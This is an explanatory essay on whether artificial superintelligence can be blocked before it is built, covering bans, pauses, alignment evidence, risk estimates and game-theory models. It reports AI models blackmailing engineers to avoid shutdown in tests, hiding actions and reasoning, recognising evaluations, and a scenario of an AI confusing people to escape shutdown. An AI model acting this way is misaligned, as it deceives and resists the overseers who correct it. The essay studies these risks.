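# Can artificial superintelligence be stopped before it is built, and what would that take?

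## What blocking superintelligence in advance means

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would be substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, including science, strategy and the design of further AI systems. Nobody has built ASI, but several large companies are trying to. Since 2023, a growing number of researchers, campaigners and public figures have argued that governments should stop these companies, either permanently or until somebody can show how to build ASI safely. Their main fear is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend.

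Blocking ASI in advance means preventing every company and every state from building the first one. Governments usually regulate a technology after a product has appeared and something has gone wrong. Advocates of prevention think this approach would fail for ASI because they expect the first one to kill everyone, whoever builds it.

### Terms and a worked example

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at about human level across all cognitive tasks, so it falls short of ASI. The press often merges the two. Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development*, for example, uses AGI as another name for superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind two of the best-known open statements on the subject, defines superintelligence more loosely, as AI that can outperform all humans at *most* cognitive tasks (Hardin,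 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The difference between "most" and "all" would matter in a law, because a system that beat every human at mathematics, programming and planning but did some other cognitive tasks badly would be superintelligent by the institute's definition but not by the stricter one.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but is far less capable than today's best models.

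Models of this kind consist of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In training, a developer feeds the model text and other data and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve its outputs. Inference means running the finished model, for instance when a chatbot answers a question. Both need computing power, or compute, which at the frontier comes from specialised chips. The usual unit of chip capacity is the H100-equivalent, named after a chip from the American company Nvidia. Training runs are usually measured by the number of arithmetic operations they take, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP.

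Training a small language model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ floating-point operations (FLOP), by the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. A single H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and would finish in about three and a half days. GPT-4 was the first model to take more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the *Summary* of a draft treaty against ASI from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. A run of that size would take the single H100 about 800 years. It would take about 50 years on a cluster of 16, which cost around $500,000 in 2025 and which MIRI compares to the equipment of a well-funded university lab. Frontier training therefore happens in data centres with many thousands of chips, and plans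 for prevention concentrate on those chips because they are scarce, expensive and physical.

AI advances through both more compute and better algorithms, which reach the same capability with less compute. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on MIRI's treaty work, pointed out that banning progress in one would not stop progress in the other. For example, a cap on the size of training runs would not stop a researcher from finding a way to get the same result from a smaller run.

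That researcher may soon be a machine. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. *RSI Is the New AGI* recounts his 1965 argument that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and quickly surpass human intelligence.

### Ban, pause, pacing and racing

A ban is one of four policies that people often confuse in this debate. It forbids anyone to build ASI, either permanently or until the world meets stated conditions. It need not affect most existing AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known advocates of a ban, write in *Can a technology really be stopped?* that ChatGPT and self-driving cars could stay, and that they would permit medical AI under oversight if it avoided "dangerous generality". They say that how much else could continue depends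 on how well inspectors can tell permitted uses of AI chips from forbidden ones.

A pause halts advances in AI capability for a limited or reviewable time. The standard example is the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023. A conditional ban also stops work that might later resume, but it puts the burden of proof on different people. A fixed pause ends unless its supporters can justify extending it, while a conditional ban continues until those who want to build ASI can justify lifting it.

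Pacing means slowing the advance of frontier models. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, became its most prominent advocate in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Under his proposal, companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Pacing on these terms postpones ASI and may make it safer, but it never requires development to stop.

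Racing is the policy of building ASI first, under the control of people one considers safe, because someone worse would otherwise build it first. Amodei came close to this position in a January 2026 essay. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* summarised him as arguing that democracies had to move fast to outpace autocracies, but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. His September plan would combine these aims by slowing companies in democratic countries together while preserving the American lead. Scher objected that a plan to run ahead of China and then use the lead for safety work leaves only a couple of months to solve every safety problem.

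### How the demand for prevention grew

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which eventually drew more than 31,000 signatures. The signatories asked all AI laboratories for a public and verifiable pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. They asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. They said they did not want to halt AI development in general.

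No leading developer stopped. Amodei later wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers could learn little from them about aligning stronger ones. Yudkowsky (2023), in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an article for TIME, argued that six months was far too short. It had taken more than 60 years to get from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023, he wrote, and making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least half as long. He called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. States would track every AI chip sold, cap the compute that anyone could use for training, lower the cap as algorithms improved, and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. MIRI's draft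 treaty of November 2025 retains most of these elements.

Far more of the industry's leaders were willing to sign a statement that contained no policy. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the signers, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind modern AI. Leaders from Meta had not signed. The statement showed that people building frontier models took the danger seriously enough to sign, but it did not commit them to slowing down.

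Yudkowsky and Soares argued again for a halt in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. The Statement on Superintelligence followed on 22 October, and Bloomberg reported its release in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Its signatories demand a prohibition on developing superintelligence until both scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. Early press coverage reported about 1,300 signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000, and the Future of Life Institute has since listed 134,015.

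The signatories disagreed about what the statement demanded. One of them, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal demand for a global ban, in contrast to the temporary pause of 2023. Hardin quotes Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, as saying it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement of adequate safety measures. By the definitions above it is a conditional ban, though Russell's reading is understandable, since a developer who satisfied both conditions could go ahead. The statement does not specify who would judge whether scientists had reached a consensus, how to measure public support, or who would enforce the prohibition in the meantime.

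### Where AI stands in late 2026

AI models could barely write a sensible line of code in 2022, but by mid-2026 they were writing most of the new code at the leading developers, according to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The length of task that models can reliably finish alone has been doubling about every four months. In March 2024 they could finish tasks that take a person four minutes; a year later, an hour and a half; and a year after that, 12 hours. In an Anthropic test in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made a small training program about 52 times faster; a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. People still chose which problems to work on and which results to trust, and in June Anthropic wrote that no system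 could yet design its own successor. But the company thinks one could soon, because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which its models already do well. OpenAI reached a milestone in automating research in September, according to Pogorelec (2026), *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Its AI agents were doing three days of work for every one by its human researchers, by the company's figures in Kahn (2026), *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects recursive self-improvement within a few years based on internal results, according to the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies had asked the US government, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to help develop tools for slowing automated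 AI research.

### What a successful block requires

Blocking ASI requires five conditions to hold at once: people can define the limit, others can detect violations, someone can stop violators, the parties prefer to comply, and the block lasts. If any one fails, an ASI could be built. If each condition had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, all five would hold about a third of the time. In practice they depend on one another. For example, good detection makes cheating less attractive.

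A rule to block ASI has to forbid something that comes earlier and is easier to measure, such as training runs above a certain size or research on certain subjects. Testers could recognise an ASI only after somebody had built it, which is too late if the first one is lethal. Nobody knows how far short of ASI to set the limit. Scher compares this to driving towards a cliff in fog, where the driver knows that the edge is getting closer but not where it is, and so should brake early. But a low limit also forbids models that would have been harmless and useful. Despite this drawback, MIRI's draft treaty forbids new training runs even at 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of a level that GPT-4 exceeded.

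Verification is how parties check that others are keeping an agreement. Limits on computing hardware are easier to verify than limits on algorithms, because a large data centre is much harder to hide than an idea for a better algorithm. Detecting a violation is of little use unless somebody can act on it in time. A breakout is when a party resumes prohibited development, secretly or openly, and the response window is the time other parties have to act before the breakout becomes decisive. If inspectors need three months to confirm a suspicion and governments need another three to agree on sanctions, a response window of two years is ample, but one of four months is too short. Automated research could shorten the window, since a violator with capable AI systems would need fewer people and less time to reach a dangerous result.

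Whether states would want to comply depends largely on what they believe about ASI. MIRI describes a coordination problem in which nobody gains from a superhuman machine that goes rogue, but AI capabilities bring real benefits and states do not want to fall behind their rivals. Scher argues that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage over opponents, whereas a misaligned ASI would kill its builder along with everyone else. A government convinced of this has no reason to cheat, but one that puts the danger at a few per cent and expects the winner to dominate the world has strong reasons both to cheat and to suspect others of cheating.

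Endurance may be the hardest to judge. If Yudkowsky's estimate is right, a block would have to hold for 30 years or more, through changes of government in every major country and steady improvement in the technology it restrains. If algorithmic progress halved the compute needed for a given capability every year, a result that once took 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 10²² after ten years, and the university-sized cluster of 16 H100s could produce it in under three weeks. By then, a fixed limit would catch almost nothing important. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit and inspecting smaller and more numerous machines, or else restrict research into more efficient algorithms.

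No single kind of evidence covers all five requirements. The argument that a first ASI would be lethal and formal models of rivalry both bear on whether states would prefer to comply. Draft treaties show what limit might be set and who would enforce it, while measurements of computing needs indicate how long that limit would remain effective. Engineering studies test whether inspectors could detect a secret project, and the record of chip export controls adds evidence on whether governments can stop a determined buyer. The history of earlier prohibitions is the only direct evidence on whether a block would last. The statements and actions of governments, companies and the public so far show how many of them want a block enough to begin one.

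## The argument that a first superintelligence is lethal whoever builds it

Yudkowsky and Soares think it makes no difference who builds the first ASI, because nobody knows how to build one that would leave humanity alive. Their claim covers any ASI made with something like today's techniques and today's understanding of AI. It rests on four premises:

1. Developers grow AI systems by training them. They do not design the inner workings and mostly do not understand them.
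2. Training does not reliably give a system the aims its developers intended.
3. An ASI with other aims could take control away from humanity, and probably would.
4. Humanity would not recover from the first such failure, so nobody would get a second try.

If all four hold, the first ASI very probably kills everyone, and a careful builder fails as surely as a reckless one.

Hardly anyone in the field disputes that developers grow AI systems. *Open problems in mechanistic interpretability* (2025), a survey of research into the insides of neural networks, says that developers design the training process but almost never understand the neural mechanisms that result. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the paper that sets out MIRI's draft treaty, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) conclude that no one can give a large model a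 particular goal by adjusting its hundreds of billions or even trillions of parameters by hand.

Soares explains the premise about aims with an analogy from evolution. He told the podcast Clearer Thinking that our ancestors' taste for sugar and fat led them to eat healthily until people invented fast food and Oreos. A small gap between what people wanted and what was good for them became a large one when technology gave them more options. Soares expects the same of AI. A model that is helpful today may be pursuing some other aim that happens to coincide with helpfulness, and once the model can do much more, pursuing that aim could stop being helpful.

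On capability, *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defence of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* against one of its reviewers, points to chess and Go, where programs passed the best human players and kept improving. Scher and colleagues think an ASI might kill people even if it were not hostile, either to stop them from building a rival AI or as a side effect of pursuing goals that leave no room for human survival.

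The last premise is about engineering under unfamiliar conditions. In his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, compares the problem to landing on Mars. Engineers can only approximate Martian conditions until the craft enters the atmosphere, and the Mars Polar Lander seems to have crashed because they had not anticipated those conditions perfectly. That failure cost more than $100 million, but other missions could follow.

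The claim that superintelligence would be lethal whoever builds it, and not merely dangerous, depends mainly on the premise about aims. A builder's good intentions matter only if the builder can pass them on to the machine. If no method for doing that exists, a cautious state can't do it any more than a military or a company can. Scher and colleagues extend the point to regulators and international standards bodies. In *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say their treaties would forbid governments from building ASI too. But the argument holds only if the method is almost wholly missing. If extra care lowered the risk from 90% to 20%, it would matter a great deal who built the machine.

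### Why the block has to come before construction

A ban imposed only after an ASI existed, or even after a model looked dangerous, could come too late, because nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous.

A finished model is also much harder to contain than an unfinished one. Training may take months in a large data centre, but the finished model is a set of files that fits on a few disks. Anyone who copies those files can run the model without repeating the training. A ban on new training runs would not stop people from running copies, so governments would have to guard the files and control inference on every cluster large enough to run the model.

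Paul Christiano thinks leading companies could not guard a very powerful AI system today. He heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, helped invent the standard method of training models on human feedback, and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in 2026. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he said that if a company built such a system and held it back for safety reasons, there was a good chance that the system or the techniques behind it would leak or be stolen.

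Yudkowsky and Soares add that a ban would intrude less on ordinary life if it came while frontier training still needed huge data centres. They write that in ten years a consumer laptop might be enough for meaningful AI development if chips and algorithms keep improving. The computer scientist Yann LeCun objects that such a ban would restrict a technology before anyone knew what it would look like.

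### What current models can show about aims

Nobody can test the premise about aims on an ASI, but researchers can test whether training gives today's models the intended aims. Their results from 2026 are mixed.

The most encouraging results come from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic had found in 2025 that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues first trained an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar dilemmas, but its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples brought it to about 1%.

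The team then matched this result with a dataset one twenty-eighth the size, in which the model advised users facing dilemmas but never faced one itself. This model also performed best on a broader audit of its behaviour. By contrast, Anthropic had trained a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on scenarios resembling the test. Its blackmail rate fell nearly to zero, but in situations very unlike the test it still misbehaved far more often than Anthropic's next models.

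These experiments count against the strongest form of the premise, which is that training can never instil an aim that carries over to new situations. They are much weaker evidence about ASI, because the models were not capable enough to take over anything, the dilemmas were fictional, and researchers could recognise bad behaviour.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, was less hopeful seven months later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reported that Claude and other AI systems had carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. So misaligned behaviour now also occurs outside fictional tests, though none of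 these incidents came close to a takeover.

Trying to correct a model could also hide a fault without fixing it. Suppose a developer penalised a model whenever its written reasoning mentioned taking a shortcut. The model might learn to stop taking shortcuts, or only to stop mentioning them. Someone who judged it by its written reasoning could not tell which had happened.

Reading a model's written reasoning is becoming less useful. Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Models can also notice that they are in a test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that translates a model's internal activity into English, and reports cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being evaluated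 but did not say so. This makes good test results less reassuring, although the tool also gives researchers a way to catch some of what a model leaves out.

Researchers are unlikely to understand models completely any time soon. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up its ambition to reverse-engineer models to work on more immediate safety problems. Anthropic's team has since made a similar change.

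People who know this evidence well can be optimistic about present models and pessimistic about later ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (writing as evhub, 2025) thought most current language models were "pretty well aligned". He said that if he had to choose, he would probably pick what Claude 3 Opus would want on full reflection over what the median human would want. But he was very worried about alignment in future systems.

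### Whether developers could correct mistakes along the way

Many critics of the book expect AI to improve gradually enough for developers to learn from each model before building the next. Clara Collier, reviewing the book for the magazine Asterisk, objected that its claim that there is only one try depends on a sudden jump in capability, which it does little to defend. Christiano has also questioned the evolutionary analogy. He suggested comparing training to a breeding programme that selects for friendliness and is run throughout by the smartest individuals who are still friendly. He thought such a programme might not break down until it had produced abilities far beyond those of present humans.

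Scher and colleagues reply that much harder alignment problems will probably appear only when AI is so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. However gradually capabilities rise, some system will be the first that could win a conflict with humanity, and developers cannot practise on it safely.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith tries to design around this difficulty in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025). Under his plan, developers first make an AI follow instructions in safe situations and check that it is not faking. They then study how its behaviour carries over from one kind of safe situation to another, until they can predict what it will do on "dangerous inputs", meaning situations in which going rogue is a real option for it. Finally, they give it instructions that rule out going rogue. Carlsmith accepts that developers cannot rehearse the dangerous case, so he relies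 on a science of generalisation. *Teaching Claude Why* is an early contribution to that science, and Lindsey's remark suggests how immature the field is.

Carlsmith expects AI systems to do much of the work, and they have begun to. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten faults, including deception and flattery. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a model and refined it against public benchmarks. For comparison, 28 experienced human researchers had up to eight hours to attempt the same task. The agents' best methods beat the humans' and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had used.

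All ten faults, however, came with a benchmark for checking whether a fix had worked. Chen and colleagues contrast them with problems that have no such benchmark, such as supervising work that people cannot judge or finding out what a model really knows. On those problems, an automated researcher could make a mistake or cheat, and its human supervisors might never notice. Aligning an ASI includes problems without benchmarks, so the experiment is good news about known faults but does not reduce the central difficulty.

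Gradual progress also means taking a risk repeatedly. If each of five successive generations of AI had an independent 10% chance of ending in disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 41%. The risk would fall from one generation to the next only if the lessons developers learned from each generation reduced it faster than the next one's greater capability increased it.

### Christiano's warning

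Christiano's opinion carries particular weight because he used to be on the other side of this dispute. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) described him as having long believed that AI would take off relatively gradually and that people would make it safe. In September 2026 he said he saw a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

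He explained why in three nights of lectures in Toronto in November. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would run things on Earth, and that a US president could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military. He put the chance of a takeover at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but he would regard a takeover as the end of human self-determination even if everyone survived.

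He also described how a takeover might begin. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes him as saying that an AI system could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals against one another. If a government then tried to shut the system down, ordinary people might not be able to tell whether the AI, the government or a technology company was to blame. In this scenario, the AI would need to persuade and confuse people, but it would not need a new weapon.

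Christiano told Patel that the danger of a takeover in the coming year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. At the current pace, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. If a takeover would require superintelligence, these figures imply a risk of more than 30% once it arrived at that pace without such precautions, which is alarming but well short of near certainty. He thought no single existing approach had a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control, and the hope was that AI systems would work out a solution themselves while they were rapidly improving.

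His figures are one expert's judgement, with no record of past takeovers to check them against. His advice is narrower than MIRI's. He wants the companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes him as saying of that work, "I think they should stop that right now."

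### When it matters who builds it

If alignment partly works, it matters who builds ASI for two reasons, the first of which is competence. Suppose a careful company's ASI would have a 5% chance of killing everyone and a careless company's a 30% chance. If the careful company stops alone and the careless one wins, the risk rises sixfold. If the chances were 98% and 99%, stopping alone would raise the risk by only one percentage point. People who favour racing and people who favour a ban can therefore agree about how companies behave but disagree about how much a careful company can reduce the risk.

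The second reason is that even an aligned ASI that obeyed its owner perfectly could make that owner a permanent dictator. Scher and colleagues write that AI could concentrate power through mass surveillance, propaganda and police-state oppression, and could help people plan cyberattacks or biological weapons. They think humanity could probably survive these harms, and that a halt would guard against them too.

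A badly designed halt could make the risks worse. In a 2026 paper on when to launch superintelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom warns that a pause with an exemption for national security would move AI work into the military, where there is less transparency and democratic oversight. He also fears that enforcing a worldwide ban could gradually lead to totalitarianism. A treaty that bound armies as well as companies would address the first concern, but it would need stronger enforcement, which would increase the risk of totalitarianism.

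### If the chance of extinction is 10%

Most people who worry about AI are less certain than Yudkowsky and Soares. Scott Alexander wrote in his Astral Codex Ten review of their book that most people in AI safety, himself included, are uncertain and confused. Scher and colleagues say many experts put the risk of extinction from future AI at around 10%. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task. In September 2026, Hinton called a 10% risk of extinction "not unreasonable".

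With about 8.2 billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction means 820 million expected deaths, excluding people not yet born. Scher and colleagues call such a risk unacceptable. They point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

That is a strong reason to do something drastic, but it does not show that a ban is right. If the risk is 10%, a safety programme that cut it to 2% would bring most of the benefit of a ban and keep the benefits of ASI. The philosopher William MacAskill, another critic of the book, made a similar point in an exchange over *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He wrote that someone could logically believe in a 10% risk that only a global moratorium could reduce, but that he knew nobody who did. Scher and colleagues come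 close, since they argue from the 10% figure to prevention as the only acceptable policy. But their argument depends mostly on their further belief that developers are not on track to solve alignment.

A lower risk also makes a ban harder to keep. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a reckless state might defect if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, but they say those are not the real odds. But a government that accepts the 10% estimate faces a gamble much more like this one than like certain death.

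### The cost of delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes the most developed case that waiting also kills people. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, many from diseases and ageing that a well-aligned superintelligence might cure. A 10% risk that superintelligence kills everyone amounts to 820 million expected deaths, about 13 years of deaths from all causes.

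Bostrom counts years of life instead of deaths, which makes waiting look even worse. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If an immediate launch has probability x of killing everyone, the average is (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which exceeds 40 as long as x is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to each life, the break-even risk would be 33%.

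Never launching is an unrealistic alternative, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let p₀ be the risk today and r the continuous rate at which it falls. Let m₀ be the present yearly death rate (1/40) and m₁ the rate after success (1/1,400). The delay that gives people now alive the most expected years is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. The formula gives these delays:

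| Risk today | Risk falls 5% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 20% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | none | 5 weeks | 1.6 years |
| 50% | 8.8 years | 9.4 years | 7.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 99% | 22 years | 16 years | 10 years | 4.9 years |

At a risk of 10%, waiting is worthwhile only if safety research removes about a fifth of the remaining risk every year. If the risk fell by 10% a year, even someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares would wait 16 years and then launch with a 19% chance of killing everyone.

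The model produces such results partly because it gives no weight to future generations and treats years of life as interchangeable. A launch certain to kill 97% of humanity would therefore break even provided the survivors lived for 1,400 years. Bostrom has replied to readers that the 97% figure describes life expectancy and is not meant to show that such a risk is acceptable. Later versions of his model, which allow for people who discount the future or dislike gambling with their lives, generally favour somewhat longer waits. He also presents his concern for existing people as one consideration among several. At 58, the mathematician Olle Häggström belongs to an age group that should be fairly impatient on Bostrom's reasoning, but in *Full speed ahead* he calls accelerating AI under present circumstances abhorrent and fears that it will kill him before he is 65.

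Counting humanity's long-term future greatly changes how long it is best to wait. *A simple model of AI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the risk from launching AI against the risk that something else destroys humanity in the meantime. Under this model, it is best to wait until another year of safety work would raise the chance of a successful launch by no more than that year's other dangers would lower it. If those dangers amount to 0.1% a year, and AI risk starts at 10% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about 22 years, whereas Bostrom's formula gives no delay. If the other dangers are 0.5% a year, the best delay is about seven and a half years, and the remaining AI risk is 4.5%. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could turn out to be a rational gamble.

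Bostrom advises moving quickly towards AGI and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully. He expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers can study the actual system, so he would delay at that point, for months or a few years. This plan is almost the reverse of blocking construction. It requires a company to keep a finished and possibly dangerous system secure while rivals catch up, and Bostrom puts the leader's current advantage at a few months. Christiano thinks such a system might well leak during the pause.

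## Formal models of whether rivals would keep a pause

A government that fears ASI might still build it if it expected a rival to do so. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help show when two such rivals would keep a pause. Most models of AI races have two players, usually the United States and China. Each outcome has a payoff, a number for how much a country values it.

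### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

People who think a pause is impossible often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, both countries would rather pause together than race together, but each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race. In a stag hunt, each country prefers to pause if it expects the other to pause, and to race if it expects the other to race. Pausing together and racing together are therefore both stable, and which one happens depends on whether the countries trust each other to pause.

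*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, derives both games from one set of assumptions. If neither country builds ASI, nothing changes, and each gets a payoff of 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, and the winner gains as much as the loser loses. But the winner may lose control of its ASI, which is a disaster for both.

Suppose winning is worth 10, losing −10 and disaster −90. If the chance of disaster is 5%, a country that races alone has an expected payoff of 95% of 10 minus 5% of 90, which is 5. The other payoffs are calculated the same way. Each cell gives country A's payoff and then country B's.

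| 5% chance of disaster | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0, 0 | −14, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A gets 5 instead of 0 by racing against a rival that pauses, and −4.5 instead of −14 by racing against one that races. At a 20% chance of disaster, the payoffs are different:

| 20% chance of disaster | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
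| **A pauses** | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| **A races** | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

Now A would lose by breaking a pause that B was keeping. A would still race if B did, because the risk of disaster would be the same either way and racing would give A an even chance of winning. These incentives make the game a stag hunt. With these values, it becomes a stag hunt at a 10% chance of disaster, or at a lower chance if disaster is worse relative to the prize.

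A government that believed Yudkowsky and Soares would be far past that point and would need very little trust in its rival to justify a pause. At a 12% chance of disaster, a country should pause only if it thinks the other is at least 81% likely to pause. That threshold falls to 44% at a 20% chance of disaster, 11% at 50%, and less than 1% at 95%.

But the pause fails if either government thinks the risk of disaster is low, even if the other is very worried. If A puts the chance of disaster at 20% and B puts it at 5%, B will race whatever A does. A can foresee this, and it prefers racing to being left behind, so it races too.

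The size of the prize also matters. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a safety treaty seemed "fanciful" because a country a few months behind might stay behind for good. A reader of the essay pointed out that ASI might also save individual leaders from dying of old age. If winning were worth 90 instead of 10, the race would remain a prisoner's dilemma until the chance of disaster reached 50%.

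A model from RAND, an American policy research organisation, gives a similar result. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found that countries tend to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the risks they perceive. When the perceived risks are larger, countries may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. The model can't be used to judge whether a ban would hold, however, because it assumes that one of the two countries will certainly develop AGI and that the countries can choose only how much care to take.

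### What one country gains by stopping alone

In both simple games, the worst outcome for a country is to pause while its rival races. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They expect the next developer to catch up in a couple of years if the United States and China both paused but did not enforce the pause elsewhere. Neither estimate includes the time needed to get from today's most advanced AI to ASI, which nobody knows.

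A lone pause could last somewhat longer than the leader's head start. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that advances partly by its own research and partly by diffusion, meaning that it picks up methods the leader has already developed. Once the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy. In a simplified version of the model with constant research speeds, the follower catches up after

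T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

months, where G is the gap in capability when the leader stops, δ is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month, and a is the follower's own monthly progress.

Suppose the follower's own research closes 3.4% of the original gap each month and diffusion closes about 13% of whatever gap remains. The follower would catch up in six months at its starting speed, but it takes 12 because diffusion slows as the gap narrows. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, took the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calculated how much diffusion they implied. In his full model, in which research also speeds up as AI improves, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start.

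How much the leader could reduce the risk by spending those 12 months on safety research depends on whether the follower's AI is still a danger afterwards. In Gan's simulation, if the leader's victory ends that danger, pausing for 12 months before winning lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% in an unrestrained race to 29%. If the follower goes on to finish its own system, the pause lowers the chance only from 99% to 94%.

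Gan also assumes that safety research works quickly, with a year of it at the normal rate removing about 64% of the danger at every later level of capability. If alignment takes decades, as Yudkowsky expects, a 12-month head start is worth very little.

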